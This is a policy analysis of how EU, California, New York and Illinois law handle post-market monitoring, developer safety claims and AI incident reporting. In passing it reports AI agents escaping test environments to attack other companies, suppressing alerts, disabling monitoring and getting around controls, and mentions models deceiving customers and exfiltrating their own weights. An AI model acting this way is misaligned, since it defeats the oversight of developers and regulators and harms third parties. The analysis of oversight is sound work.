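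The last example covers developments suggesting that the original assessment was materially inaccurate, such as evidence against the tests' "external validity", meaning how well their results predict behaviour outside the test. If logs showed a model deceiving customers in ways it never had during evaluation, the developer would have to reconsider every conclusion based on those evaluations, even if nobody had suffered serious harm.

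A signatory that updates its Model Report must repeat the full risk assessment, although it can reuse the parts that are still appropriate. It identifies the risks, analyses them with new evaluations where necessary, and decides whether they are still acceptable. If they aren't, it must take appropriate measures before it proceeds, such as adding safeguards or restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model, and then assess the risks again. The new report must include a changelog that explains how and why it has changed. The AI Office could compare versions to see which claims a signatory had abandoned and what evidence had persuaded it.

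A company that changes its model must finish the assessment and the update before releasing the change. When monitoring gives it grounds for an update, it "should" complete the update within a reasonable time after learning of them. It then has five business days from internal approval to give the AI Office access to the updated report. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report and take up to 15 business days to provide the rest. None of these periods limits how long a company can spend deciding whether the evidence is serious enough to require an update.

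Regular updates partly make up for this. A signatory must send an updated report at least every six months for each model that is among its most capable on the market. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk.

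The exception for unchanged models leaves a gap, because use can change while the model stays the same. People might use a model to write marketing copy for six months, then to help run hospital computer networks for the next six. The signatory would still have to update the report if it recognised this as a material change in use, but the six-month deadline wouldn't require it to check for one. Fast release schedules create another gap, because regular report updates stop once newer models overtake an old one, even if millions of people still use the old one through products built on it.

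### Models judged similarly safe or safer

Developers often release models that resemble their earlier ones, such as a smaller and cheaper version. The Code lets a signatory do less work on these models by comparing them with a "safe reference model", which the signatory must know well and have no reasonable grounds to consider unsafe.

The new model must meet three conditions for a given systemic risk. The signatory must not foresee any materially different way for the model to cause harm. The model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant short benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small improvements that don't materially raise the risk. The signatory must also know of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that could materially raise the risk.

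A model that qualifies is exempt from outside evaluation before release and from the duty to give evaluators access afterwards. If it qualifies for every systemic risk, it is also exempt from the six-month updates. The signatory doesn't have to publish a summary of its Model Report either. The rest of Measure 3.5 still applies, so the signatory must keep monitoring the model itself.

There is a good case for the exemption, because putting a weaker version of a carefully tested large model through the same process would occupy scarce evaluators for weeks, and they would probably learn little. But the comparison is only as reliable as the original assessment, and some reference models were never assessed under the Code. Any model released before the chapter was published in July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the full process, as long as it meets the other two requirements.

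Benchmarks may also miss the most important differences between models. Two models with the same scores on a hacking test could differ in how likely they are to deceive users, and the signatory has to account for this difference only if it knows about it. External evaluators might find the difference, but the exemption removes their right to access the model.

If monitoring shows that a reference model is more dangerous than its developer believed, the model loses its status as a reference. The signatory then has six months to find another reference for every model that relied on it, or to complete the steps it skipped for those models. They can stay on sale in the meantime unless the signatory determines that their own risks are unacceptable.

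### Use that the developer cannot see

A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers can, in principle, examine every conversation, but much of the use of general-purpose models happens elsewhere.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are the hardest to monitor. Users can run a model on their own computers, retrain it to remove its refusals and pass on the result, and the developer receives no logs. Outside researchers can also study the model, so its capabilities may be better understood than those of a closed model, but its effects are harder to trace. The developer mostly has to rely on forums, malware and voluntary reports. Under the Code, monitoring lasts until the model's retirement from the market, so the duty arguably ends when the developer withdraws the model, although copies remain in use.

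Developers can have the same difficulty with models they never publish. A bank or a defence ministry may pay to run a model on its own systems so that no data leaves the building. Other customers use the developer's servers under zero-retention contracts, in which the developer agrees not to store their prompts or the model's answers. If the contract allows it, the developer can still check these conversations automatically as they happen and keep a count of the results, but it can't recheck them when someone later discovers a new kind of misuse.

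If another company builds a medical assistant on a signatory's model, the signatory may see the model's inputs and outputs but not what the doctor did with the answer. Measure 3.5 requires signatories to monitor a model inside products only where they provide or deploy those products themselves. For other companies' products, a signatory must document what it knows about how they integrate the model. A recital encourages information-sharing agreements, but no measure obliges a downstream company to sign one.

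These gaps could mislead a developer even if it perfectly monitored everything it could see. Suppose a Model Report claims that safeguards stop all but 1 in 1,000 requests for help with serious cyberattacks. In one quarter, people make 10,000 such requests, 8,000 where the developer can review the logs and 2,000 under zero-retention contracts.

| Where the requests came from | Requests | Safeguard failures | Failure rate |
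|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewable logs | 8,000 | 4 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Zero-retention contracts | 2,000 | 20 | 1 in 100 |
| All use | 10,000 | 24 | About 1 in 420 |

The safeguards fail more than twice as often as the developer claimed, but the developer sees only the first row and concludes that they work twice as well as it claimed. A difference this large between the rows is plausible, because attackers have a reason to choose places where no one can review their earlier attempts. A careful signatory would at least estimate how much of its model's use it can't see and include that in its safety margin. The Code requires the margin to allow for uncertainty in the assessment, but doesn't specifically require this estimate.

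### Non-signatories and published frameworks

Developers that didn't sign the Code don't have to follow Measure 3.5. *Article 55* requires them either to comply with a European harmonised standard or to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. They could propose a quite different way of monitoring, but they would have to justify it without relying on the Code. Euronews (2025) reported in August that the Commission had told non-signatories to expect more scrutiny.

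Providers that have not signed the Code would probably not succeed in arguing that they have no duty to monitor because Article 55 never mentions monitoring. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described monitoring a model on the market as an obligation under the AI Act itself. Few companies are likely to make this argument, since the European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed.

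A signatory must describe its methods in a Safety and Security Framework, the document that sets out how it manages systemic risk across its models. METR (2025) published a template whose headings closely follow the Code. Its chapter on post-market monitoring has sections on monitoring methods and independent external evaluators. But the Code requires only a high-level description of the company's processes. The AI Office receives the unredacted framework, while the public gets a summary only under the same narrow condition as for a Model Report. A company can therefore say it monitors for misuse without publishing how many conversations it checks, how much use it can't see, or what it found last year.

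### The AI Office's questions about monitoring

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. A legal note on Mondaq gives 29 August, but Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August, so 24 August is almost certainly right.

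More than 30 companies received requests. Virkkunen later said that questions about safety had gone to about ten developers of the most advanced models and questions about copyright to about 20 companies, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. *KI-Angriffe* (dpa, 2026) reported that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies.

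The safety requests covered much of Measure 3.5. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which draws on reporting by the news site Euractiv, the Commission asked companies how they monitor the use of their models after release, what access they give external evaluators, and what they do about the evaluators' safety recommendations. The last question is useful because the Code protects evaluators' right to publish but doesn't specifically require a signatory to respond to their findings. The Commission also sent the companies guidance on conducting external evaluations.

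According to Mondaq, providers of general-purpose models risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of their global annual turnover if they ignore a request or give a misleading answer.

ECO reported that by 9 November the companies had replied and the AI Office was analysing their answers. The Commission has not said publicly what it learned about their monitoring. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which their models broke out of test environments and into other companies' systems. Virkkunen said that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, partly because companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

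This is one of the few pieces of public evidence about how well developers can monitor their models, and it isn't encouraging. The incidents happened during testing, where the developer chooses the tasks and can record everything. Noticing similar behaviour in a customer's product, or on a server the developer can't access, should be harder. On 4 December a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*).

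If written answers aren't enough, the Commission can test a model itself under Article 92. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* sets out the procedure, which took effect on 10 August 2026. It covers the appointment of independent experts and the technical means of access, and the Commission can specify how quickly the model must respond during the tests. Such an evaluation could show that a capability claim was wrong, but to check a claim about misuse by real users, the AI Office would need the developer's monitoring data and staff with time to review it.

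Staffing may be the tighter limit on oversight. Lawfare describes the unit overseeing models with systemic risk as small, and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit, assuming that only 5 to 15 companies would have to comply. They also warned that hundreds of models could exceed the Act's computing threshold within a few years.

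## What California requires developers to disclose besides incidents

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) has no equivalent of Article 72 or Measure 3.5. It does not require developers to collect or review evidence about how a released model behaves or how people use it.

Some of the statute's duties do presuppose a little monitoring. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident after discovering it, so it needs some way to discover one. A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a framework that describes how it identifies such incidents. But the statute sets no minimum standard for identifying them, so a promise to investigate credible complaints might be enough. In practice, reporting mostly depends on monitoring, because a company that isn't watching its model will have few incidents to report. The legislature's findings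 instead state that incident reporting systems make it possible to monitor the effects of AI after release.

Apart from incident reports, developers have to produce three kinds of document, and these contain very different amounts of evidence from real use.

### The published framework

A frontier AI framework describes how a developer manages catastrophic risk across all its frontier models. It must cover ten topics, including the developer's capability thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors and security for model weights. These topics describe methods, so a framework can comply without containing any evidence from the models' use. The framework matters because it records what the developer has promised to do.

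A developer's framework must explain how the company will revisit and update it, including "any criteria that trigger updates". These criteria could include evidence from use. For example, a company could commit to lowering its threshold for dangerous hacking ability if a model below that threshold helped with a serious attack. But the word "any" suggests that a company need not have such criteria. Signatories to the EU's Code have less freedom, since they must list the conditions that would undermine their case for each model.

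The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Outsiders can compare versions to see which promises the developer has weakened, though the statute sets no standard for the justification.

Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The unredacted text could later help an investigator learn what the company believed at the time.

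### The transparency report at release

Every frontier developer must publish basic information about a new model, such as its release date, intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large frontier developers must also publish summaries of risk assessments, which this report treats as California's main pre-release claim. A developer can put all of this in a system card, the technical document that AI companies already publish with most new models.

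The report is due no later than the model's release, so it can't contain evidence from the public's use of that model. It could include evidence from use by staff or early customers, or from a previous model. For example, it would be useful to know that careful monitoring had found no successful misuse in a billion conversations with a similar model, but the statute doesn't require developers to include this.

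California requires a developer to publish another transparency report only when it releases a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one, and the developer's own framework explains how it decides what counts as substantial. A model could therefore stay on sale for three years with its original report, even if the developer learned in the first month that part of the report was wrong. People might send useful complaints to the required contact address, but the developer has no duty to count or publish them.

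SB 53 does not require a transparency report for a model that never leaves the company, because the requirement applies only when a model is deployed. The law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, and excludes sharing it mainly for development or evaluation.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

AI companies often use a model internally before they release it, so some of the risks begin before release. For instance, an AI agent that writes code may be able to interfere with the software that supervises it. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

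A large frontier developer must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do this every three months unless it specifies another reasonable schedule in writing. Of the three documents, this summary is the most likely to contain evidence from real use, because a company can record everything its own agents do. It is also the only one that developers must produce regularly even when a model hasn't changed, so officials could compare the summaries over time.

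The comparison may be difficult, because the statute doesn't specify what a summary must contain. Suppose a developer reports four cases of agents getting around a control in one quarter and eight in the next. If the agents completed one million tasks in the first quarter and four million in the second, the rate fell by half, from four per million to two, even though the number of cases doubled. Cal OES could work this out only if the developer also gave the number of tasks, and nothing specifically requires that.

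The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and Cal OES must restrict access to staff with a specific need to see them. The statute requires the office to review developers' incident reports but does not require it to review these summaries. The annual public report that Cal OES must produce from 2027 covers only incidents.

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that it had misled the public about safety. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed fewer cases. Because the summaries are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether Cal OES had already heard about any of them.

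Even a complete record of internal use would test only some claims. It could reveal a model that deceives its developer, but records of how OpenAI's engineers use a model are unlikely to show how often terrorists can get past its safeguards.

### When a developer's claim turns out to be wrong

Two provisions give a developer's earlier statements legal weight. The first bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a frontier model or how the developer manages that risk. For large frontier developers, it also covers statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban applies to blog posts and interviews as well as the required documents, so a company that falsely claimed to check for misuse around the clock could break the law even though SB 53 doesn't require it to check for misuse at all.

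The ban doesn't apply to statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. Both conditions must hold, so an honest but reckless claim isn't protected.

The other provision makes a large frontier developer liable for failing to comply with its own framework, with no good-faith exception. The penalty under either provision is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

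Suppose a large frontier developer states that its new model poses a low risk of catastrophic cyberattacks, because novices using it in tests couldn't break into a well-defended network. Eight months later, the company confirms that three people with no hacking experience have used the model to break into hospital networks.

The attorney general would first have to show that the statement was materially false or misleading. The break-ins disprove the premise about novices, but the conclusion that the risk was low could still be true, since hospitals might be unusually easy targets.

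Even if the statement was false, the developer could rely on the exception if it had tested the model carefully and reported the results honestly. This seems fair, since companies penalized for every honest mistake would publish as little as possible. But it means the ban covers only dishonest or careless claims, so evidence from the model's use would matter mainly as a reason to investigate. The attorney general might then discover, for example, that a novice had succeeded in one of the original tests and that the company had left this out.

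The table shows how the two provisions would probably apply, depending on what the developer did.

| What the developer did | Did it break the false-statement ban? | Did it break its own framework? |
|---|---|---|
| Tested carefully but reached the wrong conclusion | No, because of the good-faith exception | No, if it ran the tests it had promised |
| Left out a test in which a novice succeeded | Probably | Only if it had promised to report such results |
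| Learned of the break-ins and said nothing | Unclear | Only if it had promised to reassess the risk |
| Learned of the break-ins and repeated its claim | Probably | Only if it had promised to reassess the risk |
| Never looked at how people used the model | Probably not | Only if it had promised to monitor |

The third row is unclear because SB 53 has no explicit duty to correct a transparency report. A court would have to decide whether leaving the old report on a website counts as repeating the statement.

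The last row is more worrying. A developer that never studies its logs can keep repeating a reassuring claim in good faith, because it hasn't seen evidence that might make repeating the claim unreasonable. A court could still find it unreasonable to keep calling a model safe without checking, but the statute gives courts little guidance.

Under the framework provision, the attorney general doesn't have to prove what the company believed, only that the company didn't do what it wrote in its framework. This works well if the promise is specific, but it also gives the company's lawyers a good reason to make the promise vague.

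The penalties are small for large frontier developers. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, the minimum for that category. The EU could fine the same company up to €15 million. SB 53 also bans smaller frontier developers from making false statements about risk, but its penalty provision doesn't cover them.

### Two disputes involving OpenAI

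The first prominent dispute over a framework came within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI treated the model as having "High" cybersecurity capability, according to the system card *GPT-5.3-Codex*, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cyber risk, to stop them from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI broke the law by releasing the model without those safeguards.

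OpenAI replied that the group had misinterpreted the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify this wording in the safety report released with the model. The dispute was about what OpenAI had promised, so neither side needed to settle how dangerous the model was.

The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Another article in Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the safeguards it was supposed to have for large-scale internal use. Such evidence could expose a broken promise, but it came from a public emergency rather than from anything SB 53 required OpenAI to publish.

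The state's lawsuit over these events relies on broader laws. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance, with penalties of $2,500 for each violation. The Unfair Competition Law covers fraudulent business practices in general, so the court may be able to judge OpenAI's statements about safety without interpreting SB 53's good-faith exception. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major lab has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

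### Who could discover a violation

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, an advocacy group that favours stronger AI regulation, argues that SB 53 includes no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state has to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions.

Whistleblowers are probably the best of these for checking a company's claims, since an employee may know both what the company said and what its logs contain. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues if they have reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. METR adds that general state law protects all California employees who report a violation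 of SB 53, such as a false statement about risk.

Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous whistleblowing and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Officers and directors normally see the disclosures every quarter, so it would be harder for them to claim later that they didn't know. From 2027 the attorney general must produce an annual report on whistleblowers' disclosures, with the details anonymised and combined.

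All this depends on the evidence existing. An employee can't reveal that a model's safeguards fail too often if nobody at the company has counted the failures.

### What New York and Illinois add

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow California closely. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), both also require summaries of risk from internal use and ban false statements. They raise the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. New York requires more detailed frameworks than California and creates an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the scheme. The added detail should make developers' promises easier to check, though neither state has adopted anything like Measure 3.5.

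Only part of the Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and sources disagree about which part. METR lists only the framework and the audit as delayed until 2028. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* also gives 2028 for transparency reports and incident reports, and lists only the ban on false statements and an annual disclosure statement as starting in 2027. The 2028 date seems more likely for incident reports, because KPMG says the state's first annual summary of them is due in January 2029. The disclosure statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, so it won't help anyone check a claim about risk.

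The main addition is the yearly Illinois audit. The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial interest in the developer. The developer must provide all reasonably necessary materials, but can require auditors to read them on its premises. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

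Suppose a company promises in its framework that staff will check 1,000 conversations a month for help with cyberattacks. The auditor could verify that they did, which no outsider has a right to do under SB 53. But the auditor wouldn't have to recheck the conversations, ask whether 1,000 was enough or decide whether the results contradicted the company's claim of low risk. If the company promised no checks on use, the auditor would have none to verify.

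### California's new rules for auditors

California still doesn't require audits, but in September 2026 it passed two laws about auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that AB 1405 creates a registry and, from 2029, bars unregistered auditors from assessing whether an AI company's internal controls, processes and systems comply with state law. Auditors can't review their own earlier work, and their reports must describe the limits of the audit and whether the company followed its internal safety standards.

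SB 813 adds a voluntary credential for "independent verification organisations", which must show that they know how to assess AI risks and choose suitable ways to measure them. If a developer invited it to, such an organisation could in principle test the developer's claim against evidence from use. Governor Gavin Newsom has since brought the preparations forward. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* gives deadlines of 1 May 2027 for the criteria these organisations must meet and 1 December 2027 for the main work on the registry.

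Companies have one legal incentive to volunteer for an audit. Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm caused by a model, the fact that the company had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A company might therefore benefit from an audit that looked only at its procedures. A developer that doubts its own claim can decline to hire an auditor. That would change if California adopts a November 2026 proposal for compulsory independent testing, which would continue after release.

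OpenAI supported both laws, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the alliance argued that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still under development.

### The case for relying on disclosure

Ziosi defends SB 53's approach as a response to an "evidence dilemma". Lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but serious harm may occur while they wait for proof. Disclosure is meant to produce evidence for better rules in the meantime, without overriding companies' technical expertise. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, similarly describe the law as a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence.

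The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex partly supports this view. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's conduct with its promises because OpenAI had published both a framework and a system card. Companies published such documents before SB 53, but the statute requires them and penalizes companies that break their promises.

Critics reply that companies still choose what to promise. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* objects that developers write the standards they are graded against, and that they tend not to keep commitments that conflict with releasing a model. An earlier bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, would have required third-party audits, but Newsom vetoed it. Wiener predicted that audit requirements could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation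 Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

The critics are right about evidence from use, which SB 53 mostly leaves to incident reports. The evidence dilemma is a good reason to avoid detailed rules about how companies manage risk, but it is also a reason to find out what happens after release. California could require a second transparency report six months after the first, stating how much people had used the model, how often the developer had found its safeguards failing, and which of its original assumptions it no longer held. Companies would still choose their own methods, and some results would need redaction, but readers could at least compare the developer's claims with what happened in use.

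### Whether federal law will replace these rules

Congress has not overridden the state laws so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a larger bill, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). In December President Trump signed an executive order threatening to withhold federal funding from states whose AI laws conflict with national policy. Some states have since narrowed their laws, but California, New York and Illinois have kept theirs.

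Several federal proposals would pre-empt at least part of these laws, replacing them with federal rules. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would do so with exceptions. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* explains that the bill would also require the very largest developers to hire licensed verifiers to judge whether their frameworks can keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. That goes further than the Illinois audit. A draft bill from Anthropic would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

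The effect on California would depend on the wording. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) describes an earlier draft from the FRONTIER Act's sponsors that would have suspended for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. States would have kept their authority over activities at or after a model's deployment. California could probably have kept requiring transparency reports, which are due at deployment. Its requirement for summaries of internal use, which contain more evidence about how models behave, would have been more likely to be suspended.

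## Deciding whether an event must be reported

A developer that learns its product may have caused harm has to decide whether the law requires an incident report. It can ask, in order, whether the law covers the system or model, what harm occurred, whether the AI caused it, and when the developer became aware.

In the EU, whether an event must be reported depends mostly on the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49) of the AI Act. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that many of the definition's terms are undefined or vague and that industry had widely criticised them. The European Commission tried to clarify them in draft guidance and invited comments until 7 November 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

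The AI Act gave the Commission until August 2025 to issue this guidance. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission doesn't appear to have published one by early December. Providers therefore have only a draft, which has no legal force and leaves some examples blank. Spain's AI supervisor has issued its own guide to reporting serious incidents, according to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides*.

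### Does the law cover the system or model?

Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, and Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. Many products, such as a shop's customer service chatbot built on a small model, fall under neither.

Providers of some high-risk systems have fewer incidents to report under the EU AI Act. Under *Article 73*, the provider of an AI medical device has to report only infringements of fundamental rights, because device law has its own rules on injuries. The maker of the cancer detector would declare its accuracy under the AI Act but report a patient's death under device law, possibly to a different authority. Anyone comparing the declared accuracy with the reported deaths would need both sets of records.

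The same reduction applies to providers of Annex III systems that have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) extends it to AI used in road traffic and in the supply of power, water and gas, because EU directives on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure already require incident reports in those sectors. But under Article 73 the exemption depends on the provider's own duties, and a software company that sells to a grid operator may not have any under those directives. The draft also treats some outages that grid operators report under the cybersecurity directive as serious incidents under the AI Act, which is hard to reconcile with exempting them.

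The AI Act's coverage of testing before release is also unclear. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that experts therefore doubted the Act applied when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke out of their test environments in 2026. A Commission official said it could apply if an escape affected the EU market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

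California avoids this problem because its duty covers any frontier model, including one the developer uses only internally. The duty also applies to smaller frontier developers. The California Legislature encourages but doesn't require reports for models trained with 10^26 operations or fewer.

### What harm occurred?

A serious incident must involve "an incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system, but the Act doesn't define either word. Under the draft guidance, a system malfunctions if it doesn't perform as intended or falls short of the performance the provider stated in the technical documentation. The draft's examples include misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy.

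Hiring software that is right 85% of the time when its provider declared 92% would therefore be malfunctioning. If a provider has disproved its own accuracy claim, the event meets this part of the definition. But the malfunction must also lead to one of the kinds of harm the Act lists.

The Act lists death and serious harm to health together. The draft counts an injury or illness as serious if, for example, it threatens the person's life, puts them in hospital or impairs a bodily function, even temporarily. Psychological illness counts if it keeps someone from significant activities such as day-to-day functioning.

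To be reportable, a disruption of critical infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible. The draft's examples of irreversible disruption include the loss of records that nobody can reconstruct and damage to a substation that would take years to replace. A day-long blackout in a city could fail this test if engineers restored everything, although the provider might still have to report any resulting deaths.

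The Act also lists infringements of EU law that protects fundamental rights, without describing them as "serious". In its draft guidance, the European Commission nevertheless interprets this to cover only significant interference with rights "on a large scale". Its examples include recruitment software that excludes candidates because of ethnicity or gender. If the software rejected one woman because of her sex, she might have a good legal claim, but the provider would probably have nothing to report. A court could disagree, since the requirement of scale appears only in the draft.

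The last item on the list is serious harm to property or the environment. Under the draft, property damage is serious if the owner can no longer use the item for its intended purpose. The cost of the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price, but it isn't decisive. The test for environmental harm draws on existing EU laws and takes into account how long the damage lasts, how far it extends and whether it can be reversed.

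### Did the AI cause it?

Under the draft's "but-for" test, a malfunction caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The link can be indirect, as when software misreads a scan and a doctor who relies on that reading chooses the wrong treatment and harms the patient. The provider's duty to report does not end just because a human made the final decision.

The draft limits reporting to systems that customers use for their intended purpose or misuse in a reasonably foreseeable way, so it excludes harm from users' unexpected errors. This limit is reasonable, but it gives the provider some discretion, because the provider usually decides first whether an error was foreseeable.

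The but-for test works poorly for statistical harm. Suppose that software for sorting emergency calls wrongly gives low priority to 100 people who then die, and that a faster ambulance would have saved 30 of them. The software led to 30 deaths, but the chance that it made the difference for any particular caller is only 30%. The draft suggests that a malfunction causes a harm if the harm would more likely than not have been avoided without it, so a provider that applied this standard to each death separately would report none of them.

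Article 73 itself requires less certainty. The provider must report once it has established a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood" of one, and after a death it must report as soon as it suspects a link. The provider should probably report the deaths under this wording, and it would help if the final guidance made this clear.

Harm involving several AI systems is another difficulty. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the draft assumes one system and one occurrence, although serious harm can build up as systems react to each other. They cite pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which pushed up prices without explicit coordination. The but-for test can handle some of these cases, since two providers would both have to report if the harm required both their systems. But if either system alone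 would have caused the harm, neither counts as a cause under the test, because the harm would have happened without it.

### When did the developer become aware?

The deadline for an EU report, between two and 15 days, is counted from when the provider became aware of the serious incident. Neither the Act nor the draft specifies how sure the provider must be to count as aware. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, a manufacturer is aware once an initial assessment gives it "a reasonable degree of certainty", according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. The same standard would be sensible for AI incidents, though nothing requires authorities to adopt it.

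The deadline can also run, "where applicable", from when the deployer becomes aware of the incident. It might therefore start when a hospital using the system learns of the incident, before the provider has heard anything. Under the draft, deployers should tell the provider within 24 hours, which partly addresses this problem. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, its duties pass to the deployer.

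If evidence of a serious incident builds up gradually, it's hard to say when the provider became aware of it. Suppose hiring software shortlists 15% of men but only 10% of equally qualified women. After 100 applicants of each sex, chance could easily explain the gap. After 2,000 of each it almost certainly couldn't, but there is no obvious day in between on which the provider became aware of a serious incident.

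The reporting deadline in California's SB 53 starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, but the law doesn't define discovery. If an incident is recorded only in logs nobody has read, the developer probably hasn't discovered it.

### Applying the EU definition to models

Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but Article 3(49) defines these as incidents or malfunctions of AI systems, and a model is only a component of a system. The definition works reasonably well when a chatbot gives lethal advice, because the system has malfunctioned. It may not cover the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), which can happen without any system malfunctioning.

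The draft guidance doesn't resolve this. It acknowledges that the definition covers only systems and refers model providers to the Code of Practice and separate Commission guidelines. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI model obligations in force* concluded that the Code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* noted in September 2026 that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be before it must be reported.

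*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets reporting deadlines for the harms in Article 3(49) and also for "a serious cybersecurity breach", which includes cyberattacks and the exfiltration of model weights. Exfiltration covers unauthorised access to the weights as well as their transfer, whether by a person or by the model itself. A signatory must also report serious harm to mental health, which Article 3(49) doesn't mention by name.

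A signatory could argue that a theft causing none of the Act's listed harms isn't reportable, because the Code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions when the two conflict. This argument is weak, since it would leave the separate entry for cybersecurity breaches with almost no purpose. It would be stronger for a developer that hasn't signed the Code.

The Code also defines awareness differently. A signatory's deadline starts when it establishes, or suspects with reasonable likelihood, that its model led to the harm. Reading about an attack on a hospital isn't enough. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies more willing to report when they are unsure.

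### California's four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 lists specific events instead of giving a general definition. Two of the four require death or bodily injury.

| Kind of incident | Does it require death or bodily injury? | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of model weights | Yes | The injury must result from the breach |
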